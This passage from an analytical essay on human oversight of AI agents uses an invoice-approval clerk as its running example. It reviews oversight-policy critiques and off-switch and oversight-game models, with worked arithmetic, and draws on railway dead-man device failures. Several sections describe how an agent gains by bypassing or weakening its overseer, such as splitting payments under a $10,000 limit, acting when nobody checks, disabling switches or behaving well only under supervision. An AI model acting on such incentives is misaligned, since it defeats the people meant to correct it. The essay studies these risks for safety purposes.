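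Green's larger complaint is that these policies make faulty tools acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, the court's worries about its errors and biases remain. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said that "what failed was a horrible investigation."

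Green wants institutions to take on the oversight that these policies assign to individuals. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. This evidence would come from experiments, ideally with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. By this standard, the invoice company could count the clerk's approval as a safeguard only after showing that clerks in her position catch bad invoices.

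This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which can run the test, unlike the clerk. A council that reviews dozens of algorithms a year could also start approving them by habit, but it would make fewer decisions and have more time for each. Green's case against individual oversight is less complete than his title implies. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he says that how far oversight can improve is an open question.

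### When hasty approvals train the agent

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow its plan, its choice of tools and its stated reasons, often while pursuing a goal of her own. The work tires her, and relying on the agent weakens the skills she needs to check it. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train the agent on her hasty approvals, each new version's requests could be even easier to approve without thinking.

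They call this loop "potential", and its links have quite different kinds of support.

| Link in the loop | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens skill and attention | Measured in some settings, with mixed results, and rarely for people who approve an agent's actions |
| The overseer approves too quickly | Users report it, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described shortcuts |
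| Developers count approval as success | Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by users' reactions; that hasty approvals enter training is an assumption |
| Training favours requests that win approval | Measured in a related case, since chatbots validate users more than people do and users prefer them; argued for approval requests |
| Those requests weaken judgement further | Studies link fluent answers to misplaced trust; the effect over repeated rounds of training is argued |

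Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that follows overseers through successive versions of an agent, so the loop as a whole is a prediction. A company could break the loop fairly easily by keeping approvals out of the training data or by counting a payment as a success only after someone has confirmed it was correct.

Their own remedies address more of the loop. The clerk could record her decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly process invoices without AI, and take enforced breaks. Her employer could drop targets that reward speed and make sure she gains nothing from saying yes. Planting errors to test her is more awkward, because Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. That risk seems less serious here, because if the clerk knows that her employer plants a few bad invoices, she has a reason to read the rest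 without thinking worse of the agent.

### Whether people, tools or alignment will solve the problem

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and cite users' complaints and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. The difference between judging a page and authorising an action is real, but the essay study is weak evidence about anyone's ability to approve a payment. The interviews with developers give a better reason for doubt. Those developers had adapted, partly by planning more carefully with the agent beforehand, but also by finding ways to review less.

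Better tools are a more promising answer, and Mitchell and colleagues partly accept it. They object that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface will fix a mismatch between the clerk's abilities and her job, or the fatigue of a long session. These objections show that tools are not enough, but design may matter more than their slogan allows. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in high-school mathematics in which students given unrestricted AI help later performed worse without it, while a version built to act as a tutor largely removed this harm. If the same holds for approvers, oversight will weaken some overseers' skills much more than others', depending on the tools they use.

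The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of the time. The legal point is weak, since a law can require something useless. Their answer to the claim that training on human preferences will produce alignment is stronger. If tired people supply the preferences, the training will reward whatever tired people like, so someone has to check their approvals against an independent measure.

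They add that developers are shifting towards feedback from AI models, which makes human feedback even less reliable as a corrective. But this also weakens their own argument about the loop, because if AI feedback replaces the clerk's approvals in training, her hasty clicks can no longer make the agent worse. Her careful refusals can no longer improve it either.

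## The view that the optimizer's incentives decide

Most of the argument so far has been about whether the clerk has time to read, keeps her skills, and has an employer who wants her to say no. Other researchers start from the agent and ask whether consulting her helps it reach its goal. If it does, a capable agent has a reason to consult her even when no rule requires it. If she only gets in the way, the agent has a reason to look for gaps in the rule, and the more capable it is, the more likely it is to find one.

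### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human it works for, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. The robot can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise her payoff.

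Suppose the human knows U and always chooses well. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U after replacing every negative value with zero. A robot that doesn't consult her can only go by the average of U, so it acts if that average is positive and switches off if it isn't, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is always worth at least as much, because it avoids every loss without giving up any gain. It is worth strictly more whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a theorem in decision theory, under which free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

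Suppose a large payment is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the agent pays at once, the average result is 6 − 4 = 2. If it first asks a clerk who makes no mistakes, she approves the good payments and refuses the bad ones, and the average result is 6. The agent gains 4 by asking, so it would ask even without a rule requiring it.

Suppose the clerk makes mistakes, as real clerks do, and gets it wrong with probability e whether the payment is good or bad. The company then gains 6 × (1 − e) from the good payments she approves and loses 4 × e on the bad ones she lets through, for a net gain of 6 − 10e. Asking her is therefore better than paying at once only if e is below 0.4.

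| The clerk | Value of asking her | The agent's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 6 | Ask |
| Errs 20% of the time | 4 | Ask |
| Errs 40% of the time | 2 | Either |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | Pay without asking |
| Approves everything | 2 | Either, until asking costs something |
| Refuses everything | 0 | Pay without asking |

The clerk who approves everything is a nominal participant. Asking her yields 2, the same as acting alone, so any drawback to asking, such as a minute's delay, makes it better to bypass her. Even an agent that isn't hostile has this incentive, because it works for the company, and the company gains nothing by waiting when her approval is certain.

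The threshold is 0.4 because the agent would err 40% of the time if it acted alone. When a good payment gains as much as a bad one loses, asking the clerk is worthwhile only if she errs less often than that. If a better agent proposes payments that are good 95% of the time, she has to err less than 5% of the time to be worth asking, so she can lose her value to the agent without getting any worse at her job. She can err more often when bad payments lose more. If each one loses 100 instead of 10, she can be wrong about a third of the time and still be worth asking.

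Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be a bad idea to offer the child an off switch. They also worked out the general case for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

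σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that she allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that chance rises as U rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. The first term offsets that loss, and it is large when the robot is unsure and her choices track the action's actual value. For a clerk who approves everything, π never rises, so the first term is zero and she has no value to the robot.

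Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Developers who respond to the formula by making an agent more unsure than its evidence warrants would lose some of that value, and they would lose more if the agent had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model treats the human's decision as the only way to learn about U. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. An invoice agent has many other sources, such as contracts and past payments.

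### Clerks who err in one direction

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues dropped the bell-curve assumption and allowed any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Asking beats acting alone when the losses the human prevents by refusing bad actions exceed the gains she gives up by refusing good ones.

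So it matters which kind of mistake the clerk makes. Suppose she skims, and approves 95% of the good payments and 60% of the bad ones. Asking her is worth 5.7 − 2.4 = 3.3, still more than the 2 from paying at once. If she instead refuses every bad payment but also 70% of the good ones, asking her is worth only 1.8, and an agent working for the company would do better without her. A rule that produces many needless refusals therefore creates pressure to bypass it.

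Wängberg and colleagues get this result by treating a person who errs as a rational person who sometimes has the opposite preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier reworking of this sort sets up an artificial situation in which the robot never learns what the human prefers. The objection is a fair criticism of the model of the person, but the arithmetic works for any clerk whose error rates the agent knows. A real agent would have to estimate those rates and could easily get them wrong.

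### An agent with a different goal

All of this assumes that the agent and the company want the same thing. Suppose instead that training gave the agent 10 points for every invoice it got paid, whether or not the company should have paid it. Paying without asking would earn 10 points per invoice, and so would asking the clerk who approves everything. Asking the perfect clerk would earn an average of 6, because she refuses four payments in ten. The agent would therefore gain an average of 4 points per invoice if she stopped reading them and approved everything. Training a clerk to catch more bad invoices would make this problem worse, because it would strengthen the agent's incentive to avoid or weaken her review.

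In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues more broadly that any agent that treats its goal as settled gains, other things being equal, by making human intervention less likely. Such an agent doesn't take a human's objection as evidence that it has the wrong goal or is pursuing the goal badly, so the possibility of intervention is only a risk to its plans. Clark argues that this holds even for a kind goal. An agent that aims at people's welfare can't achieve it by killing them, but it can make them less likely to use their veto without harming anyone. In the extreme case, people would keep an authority "intact in form and idle in force", which is nominal participation across a whole society.

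Clark doesn't predict that every such agent will do this. An agent might comply, make itself indispensable or influence the people who hold the veto, depending on what it would have to give up in each case. His claim doesn't apply where weakening the veto wouldn't benefit the agent on balance. He also accepts that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in real systems, and that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal. He advises keeping the veto easy to comply with and hard to evade. For the invoice company, this would mean deciding quickly on honest requests and regularly searching the accounts for split payments.

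The reversal depends on the agent being uncertain in the right way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and argues that it should accept correction despite them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants by working with her. If the developers get the robot's starting beliefs wrong, it may be confident about the wrong thing and see no reason to ask. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Carey's work, suggests relying on something smaller, such as a single module that someone has verified to be correct. The $10,000 limit in the payment software is a very small module. It requires a click whatever the agent believes, but it checks only the amount.

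Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examined three other assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that giving feedback has no downside for her. When there are more rounds, shutdown also ends the robot's chance to learn and act later, so it has more to lose by waiting for her decision. An approval gate has an advantage here because the agent can still make the next payment if the clerk refuses one, so it has much less reason to avoid a refusal than a shutdown.

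### When the agent and the person know different things

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows, but an approver rarely does. An agent may have searched ten years of invoices, while the clerk who approves its actions may have heard about a dispute that isn't in the files. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side information the other lacks. The AI can always leave the decision to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer to her if it knows everything she knows. But when each knows something the other doesn't, they proved, an AI can sometimes do better by acting without her, even when it shares her payoffs and she is perfectly rational.

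The paper's example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has code for the job, and only it knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
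|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user can base her decision only on her version number. Running the code averages −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The average payoff over the four combinations of version and code type is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best plan is for the AI to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. A rule that made the AI ask every time would lower the average by 3/4 per job, which gives both of them an incentive to remove the rule.

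Giving the human more information can make the AI ask her less. Garber and colleagues show this with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of code. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. When she sees the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking and consult her only about the other, for an average payoff of 4/3. Asking every time would then average only 7/6. The extra digit lets her make better use of what she can infer from being asked, so asking selectively becomes worthwhile.

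In other examples, the AI defers less when it has less information, or when it can choose from more messages to send the human before either acts. A better screen for the clerk, or a longer summary from the agent, may therefore not increase consultation. If the human ignores what a request implies, giving her more information can even lower the payoff, so the AI could gain by showing her less.

These examples prove that such things can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they do. Their model has a single round and free human feedback. The AI in it acts alone only when this raises the human's payoff, but they still see reason to worry because that payoff may leave out things the human cares about. A written goal for a payment agent would surely leave out some of these things.

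Asking can also fail when the stakes are high and both sides want the same outcome. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket. Grabbing an item at high speed would probably topple the whole stack. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She values a safe grab at +430 and a hazardous one at −840, for an average of +49, so she would approve. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to approve whatever happens, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

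The operator would have stopped the grab if she had known what a request meant. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer the hazard from the request and say no. Tong concludes that requests should be credible, or scarce enough to carry information. She could also learn what requests mean over many rounds, but only after stacks had toppled.

This is a good reason to ask the clerk about fewer payments, besides saving her time. When the software sends her every payment above $10,000, she learns from a request only that the amount is large. If it sent her only the payments the agent had doubts about, each request would be a warning. But the agent would then control what she sees, so this works only if the agent shares the company's goal.

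### Making it worthwhile to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, tried to set up the incentives so that an agent asks at the right moments. At each step the agent chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can change the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. If the agent plays, she can't stop it, so this is weaker than the invoice company's approval gate. Overman and Bayati chose this weaker setup to study what makes an agent defer when nothing forces it to.

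Their main theorem is that if an agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. The theorem assumes that the game is a "Markov potential game", in which one shared function measures what either player gains by changing its own behaviour. It also requires what they call the ask-burden assumption, that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often.

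A designer can satisfy both by giving the two players the same reward, but the theorem then becomes nearly trivial, since anything that helps one of them helps the other. The approach is more useful as a specification. Overman and Bayati propose a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any completely safe way of working together exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can lower its penalty for asking or overseeing alone without giving up safety. They also bound the loss in task performance if the human's corrections are nearly as good as what the agent would have done.

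The guarantee weakens when the players' rewards differ. If each player's reward departs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ) when the agent stops asking in some situation, where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. When γ is 0.99, the value used to train the first agent, the limit is 400κ. In the worst case, a small disagreement at each step could therefore do real damage over a long task.

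They tested the idea on a simulated grid where lava had appeared on the agent's usual routes after its training. The human player picked a random safe move without knowing the goal. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and both players intervened 28.2% of the time. They then trained language models using a set of 144 scenarios, 30 of which they held out for testing. In each scenario, an AI assistant uses tools such as email, payment services or smart locks, and the user's instructions leave out something important. The agent learned to ask 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% of the time at safe ones.

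The "human" in that experiment was a second language model, which learned to oversee the risky steps 99.8% of the time. A person might get tired of overseeing that often. The researchers had also marked which steps were risky and built the penalties into the reward. The results are good evidence that a model can learn when to ask if its reward correctly penalizes unsafe actions, but they don't show what happens when a company rewards an agent for finished tasks and nobody notices some of the harm.

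### What an agent learns when someone blocks it

An incentive affects an agent's behaviour only if something, such as training, makes the agent respond to it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares what several methods of reinforcement learning (training by reward) teach an agent when someone sometimes changes its actions.

The usual model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Langlois and Everitt define a modified-action Markov decision process, in which the agent's policy chooses an action and a separate rule then determines what the agent does. If the agent chooses to pay $24,000 and the clerk refuses, the chosen action is the payment and the executed action is doing nothing. The rule can depend on the agent's whole policy, so it can also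 represent a supervisor who tests the agent before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt identify two ways an agent might avoid such changes. An agent with an adversarial state incentive steers towards situations where the changes constrain it less, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling its off switch in advance. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive chooses its present behaviour so that it doesn't trigger the change. The invoice agent would be acting on a state incentive if it held large payments until a day when nobody was checking, and on a policy incentive if it split them into instalments under $10,000.

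Which of these an agent learns depends on how its training assigns credit. The simplest method, direct reward maximisation, tries out whole policies and keeps whichever gets the most reward. If a policy gets more reward by avoiding the clerk, the method favours it regardless of how the policy avoids her, so it allows both incentives.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state. After every step it updates the estimate for the executed action, using the reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. This update assumes the agent will be able to take that best action. When the clerk refuses the $24,000 payment, the executed action is doing nothing, so Q-learning updates the estimate for doing nothing and leaves the estimate for the payment as high as before. The agent keeps submitting large payments as if the clerk weren't there, so it has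 neither incentive.

A related method, Sarsa, uses the agent's next action instead of the best one. It has two versions when someone can change that action. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy chose, so it ignores interventions, as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the executed action, so its estimate of a state includes the interventions there, and the agent learns to avoid closely supervised states. But the agent still chooses its current action as if nobody will interfere, so it has the state incentive and lacks the policy incentive.

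Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in three small simulated worlds. In the supervised task, the agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it could do the job properly or exploit a flaw for one extra point. Working in reality earned two more points. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, she made the agent abort and lose three points. In the off-switch task, the agent could disable a switch that might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. In the whisky task, it could drink a bottle for a small reward, but most of its later moves would then be random.

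| Training method | Supervised task | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw everywhere and gets caught | Leaves it alone | Drinks it |
| Virtual Sarsa | Exploits the flaw everywhere and gets caught | Leaves it alone | Drinks it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there | Disables it | Avoids it |
| Evolution strategies, a form of direct reward maximisation | Behaves well in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality | Disables it | Avoids it |

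In the supervised task, each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies received the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa received little, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable, because a supervisor who keeps catching the agent discovers that something is wrong with its reward. But the whisky task shows that an agent that ignores every interference with its actions will also ignore the harm it does to its own ability to act.

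These results count against the simplest version of the incentive view, in which any agent trained by reward will learn to avoid whatever blocks it. With the same supervisor and the same reward, some training methods produced an agent that evaded her, and others produced one that never took her into account. Even for a single method, the result can depend on what the training data record. A Q-learning agent ignores the clerk only if the data record what it actually did. If they record what it tried to do, her refusals become part of how the environment responds to attempting a large payment, and the agent can learn to avoid them.

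The implications for AI agents built on language models are less clear. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs cover learners that keep a table of values, and their test worlds were tiny. Overman and Bayati trained language models, but used policy gradient methods, which make rewarded behaviour more likely and weren't among the four methods Langlois and Everitt tested. Neither work establishes which of the two incentives a commercial agent's training creates, although there is separate evidence that trained models sometimes seek reward.

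### Four questions that divide the three views

Schulman's leash, Bainbridge's account of idle operators and the off-switch game lead to different expectations about the invoice clerk. The disagreements are about four questions, and evidence from outside the models is available for each.

Schulman's quiz depends on the assumption that a well-designed signal can prove someone is paying attention. Bainbridge's log-keepers are a reason to doubt this, since they kept their logs without paying attention. If incentives decide, whether the signal works depends on whether faking it is easier than paying attention, because anyone who finds the check a nuisance will look for the easier way.

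It is also unclear whether people defeat safeguards only when they benefit from doing so. If incentives explain most of this behavior, workers should bypass the devices that slow them down and leave the others alone, and a company could protect its approval gate by making it quick to use. If workers also bypass devices that barely slow them down, or tolerate ones that slow them down a lot, then habit, training and device design must matter too.

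The calculations in the off-switch game need an error rate for the clerk, and only experiments with people can provide one. The experiments need to test whether a person who is present and has to decide still judges for herself. If she catches most of the bad payments, requiring her approval can constrain the agent, and an agent that shares the company's goal has a reason to ask her. If she mostly follows the agent's recommendation, she is closer to the clerk in the table who approves everything, and the company gains little from the delay.

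The last question is whether training teaches an AI agent to get past the clerk who approves its payments. The agent might learn nothing about her, like the Q-learning agent that kept getting caught. Or it might learn which requests she accepts and which payments never reach her, and the approval rule would then weaken even if she stayed just as careful.

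## Can a device tell an attentive person from a substitute? Evidence from railways

Railways have tried for decades to build a device that stops a train when its driver is no longer paying attention. Like the invoice company's software, equipment in the cab can detect only a physical act, such as a pressed pedal. Engineers have changed the required act several times, often because something other than an attentive driver kept producing it.

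### A pedal the driver must hold down

The simplest dead-man device is a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position while the train moves. It works only if an incapacitated driver lets go, and anything that presses as hard as a foot can also hold a pedal down.

On Canadian National Railway, many locomotive engineers found the pedal tiresome and put a weight on it, often a worn-out brake shoe. A public inquiry under Justice René Foisy drew attention to this practice after a freight train ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, on 8 February 1986 and hit a passenger train head-on, killing 23 people. The freight crew hadn't slowed for the earlier caution signal either. The inquiry thought that the engineer, who was in very poor health, might have fallen asleep or had a heart attack or stroke. Nobody knows whether he had weighted his pedal that morning, because the collision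 destroyed the lead locomotive. The case is therefore good evidence that engineers commonly defeated the pedal, but not that doing so caused the crash.

The freight train's second locomotive had a better device, which would have braked the train unless the crew pressed a button, or did something similar, at regular intervals. But that locomotive lacked a "comfort cab", and both management and the union liked to put the more comfortable locomotives in front.

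A dead-man pedal can fail to detect an inattentive driver even when nobody has tampered with it. On 1 December 2013, a Metro-North commuter train derailed in the Bronx, killing four people and injuring 61, according to *Metro-North Railroad Derailment*, a brief from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The train had entered a sharp curve at 82 miles per hour, where the limit was 30. The board concluded that the engineer had fallen asleep because of a sleep disorder and a drastic change in his shifts, as the radio station WAMC (2014) reported. His cab had a dead-man pedal, and investigators who tested it found nothing wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NTSB* (2013). His foot presumably stayed on the pedal while he slept.

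This train also had a more demanding device in the wrong place. WNYC's *Metro-North Safety Features Differ by Direction* (2013) explains that Metro-North's locomotives had an alarm to keep the engineer awake, but on southbound trains the locomotive was at the back and the engineer sat in a cab at the front with only the pedal. Like Canadian National, Metro-North owned equipment that might have helped but arranged the train in a way that left it unused.

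### How a driver's legs held the pedal at Waterfall

Investigators learned the most about how a dead-man pedal fails from an accident near Waterfall, south of Sydney, on 31 January 2003. They found it highly probable that the driver became incapacitated shortly after leaving Waterfall station, possibly because of a heart problem, with the train at full power. The train reached about 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 and overturned, killing him and six passengers. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the railway's two safeguards against an incapacitated driver, the dead-man system and the guard at the back of the train, both failed.

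The driver weighed about 118 kg, and the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal down. To test this, the investigators had three police volunteers of his height and weight play an unconscious driver in a train simulator. A person over 110 kg with both feet well forward held the pedal down without trying. Someone of the driver's build could also hold it down with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee or foot wedged against the fittings. The investigators then reproduced some of these results on a real train.

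They also found that setting a pedal took a force of 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it set took only about 39 to 54, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kilogram bag. Nobody had specified a minimum holding force. After an accident on another city railway, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) noted that the weight of a driver's lower leg could be enough to hold a pedal, even if the driver was incapacitated.

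Some accounts of Waterfall say that 44% of Sydney's train drivers had legs heavy enough to defeat the pedal. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' threshold of 110 kg, unless nearly half the drivers weighed more than that. Lighter drivers may have been able to defeat the pedal in some postures, but the threshold is the safer figure to use because it comes from a test.

All of this was accidental, but the investigators also found signs of deliberate defeat. Some drivers knew of colleagues who wedged a red signalling flag between the desk and the pedal. Marks under a desk in the crashed train's rear car fitted a flag handle, and the investigators found similar marks in all 29 cars of a random sample. In eight cars someone had stuck a gum-like substance in the footwell, apparently for grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers more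 likely. The marks can't show how many drivers did this or how often. Nothing suggested that the driver who died had ever done it.

The two kinds of defeat call for opposite designs. A stiffer pedal would be harder for a limp leg to hold down, but it would also tire a conscious driver, who would then have more reason to use the flag instead. Drivers had already complained about injuries resembling repetitive strain.

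The railway had known for more than 14 years that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote that his own legs would do so if he put his feet at the front of the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it couldn't reproduce this, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Many letters and risk assessments followed, some about adding a vigilance device. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had improved the pedal's safety. Five days after the crash, a driver reported that a foot wedged under the heater could override the system, and the railway treated this as new information in its documents.

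The train had no vigilance device. The driver's last probable action was to apply full power, about 70 seconds before the train overturned. A study for a separate commission of inquiry concluded that a vigilance device like those on some of Sydney's intercity trains would have braked the train in time. The investigators accepted this but warned that elsewhere on the network a train could become unsafe in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle.

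The second safeguard was the guard, who had access to a working emergency brake. He eventually noticed that the train hadn't braked at the usual place, but by then it was too late. Nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train or to decide when to stop one. He was probably very tired, he knew the driver as a careful man, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers at all.

### A button to press at intervals

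French engineers had encountered the problem of substitutes much earlier. Drivers on national railway trains had to grip a hoop along with the control wheel, but they found that a strap could do this for them, which left them free to walk around the cab on non-stop runs of several hours. *Questions raised on the design of the "dead-man" device installed on trams* (Foot and Doniol-Shaw, 2008) describes how the railway responded in 1965 with a device known by its French initials, VACMA. The driver has to hold a control down and also release it briefly at intervals, which a strap can't do.

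On French trains, the driver can hold the control for up to 55 seconds and release it for up to five. The limits are 30 and two seconds on metros, and 12 and two seconds on many trams. When the driver exceeds either limit, a buzzer sounds, and the emergency brake engages if the driver does not respond.

The original specification for this device required that drivers be able to operate it unconsciously, so that the constant repetition wouldn't be a burden. A driver who works the control without thinking is therefore using it as its designers intended, although safety rules and experts came to describe the device as a check on vigilance. Foot and Doniol-Shaw endorse the view that it can reliably show only that the driver is physically in the cab.

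*Human operator efficiency in monotonous transport operations* (Coblentz, Cabon and Ignazi, 1989) compared people's use of a dead-man pedal with recordings of their brain activity during a monotonous simulated drive in the laboratory. Foot and Doniol-Shaw quote French research from 1991 in which people whose vigilance had dropped kept operating the pedal but failed to respond to speed limits and stop signals. They also released the pedal more often and for longer. The timing of the releases therefore carried some information about drowsiness, but a device that checks only whether each release stays within its limit discards most of that information.

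A tram driver in Rouen did much the same in August 2004. The driver had probably become drowsy and operated the device at least twice without seeing the tram stopped at the station ahead, then ran into it.

At Beresfield, New South Wales, a coal train hit the back of another on 23 October 1997, seriously injuring both members of its crew. Its vigilance system flashed a light after 60 seconds without a response, rang a bell 17 seconds later and braked after another 17. At 63 km/h, its speed as it passed the stop signal, the train would travel more than a mile in those 94 seconds. According to the NSW Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision*, someone in the cab pressed the button twice between a caution signal and the stop signal, and the train slowed for neither signal. The presses came 26 seconds apart, so the second came well before the light was next due to flash. Someone seems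 to have been pressing the button out of habit, without waiting for the prompt.

The investigators thought the driver was probably not asleep, since he had just waved back to the driver of a passing train. They thought he was probably in a state in which people can still do simple, familiar tasks but can't respond quickly to anything more demanding. Each man had a button, so his colleague could have pressed it instead. Having a second person in the cab didn't help, since both men were probably tired for the same reasons.

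Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, examined the system used on similar locomotives and concluded that drivers could operate it largely without conscious attention. They recommended improvements that they expected would make a repeat of the accident less likely but still possible.

### Warnings tied to particular signals

The Beresfield investigators suggested two better designs. One would require a range of specific responses at random times. The other would recognise caution and stop signals, and brake the train unless the driver explicitly acknowledged them.

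Britain already had something close to the second. Its Automatic Warning System sounds a chime in the cab about 200 yards before a green signal. Before a caution or stop signal it sounds a horn, and the driver has six seconds to press a button or the train brakes automatically. A display then stays on as a reminder. Unlike the Australian button, this system responds to what is ahead on the track.

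On 5 October 1999 a driver leaving London's Paddington station cancelled three of these warnings in a row. The first was for a double yellow signal (preliminary caution), the second for a single yellow (caution) and the third for a red. About two seconds after cancelling the third warning, he accelerated past the red signal. His train met a high-speed train at Ladbroke Grove at a combined speed of 130 miles per hour, and 31 people died, including both drivers.

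The official inquiry had no doubt that the driver believed the signal showed proceed. Stanton and Walker, in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, suggest that he had forgotten the previous caution and took the last horn to be about something else; two speed-restriction signs stood close to the red signal. He may also have wrongly assumed that he had set a switch meant to remind him not to apply power. This is a reconstruction, since he couldn't be asked, but other drivers had passed the same signal at red before him.

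Ladbroke Grove differs from Beresfield because Stanton and Walker's account doesn't depend on the driver being drowsy. The driver was changing speed and pressing the right button in time. But the horn and the button were the same for a double yellow, a single yellow and a red, so pressing the button showed that he had heard a warning but not which signal he thought it was for. The invoice clerk's approval button has the same weakness if she makes the same click for a routine payment as for a first payment to a new account.

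### Timers reset by driving

Newer devices count ordinary driving as a response. On the mining company BHP's locomotives in Western Australia, moving the throttle or brake or sounding the horn resets the timer, so the driver has to press a button only after doing nothing for a while. This reduces pointless prompts, and operating the controls seems better evidence of attention than pressing a button that does nothing else.

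Audible alerts that the driver had to answer didn't prevent a collision near Port Hedland on 2 March 2024, which ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B* (2024) describes. Two ore trains were queuing to unload. The driver of the second train began to move forward, intending to stop 200 metres behind the first, and answered four alerts over the next few minutes, the last of them 14 seconds before the trains collided at about 12 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The driver remembered moving the throttle to its first position but not hearing or answering any of the alerts.

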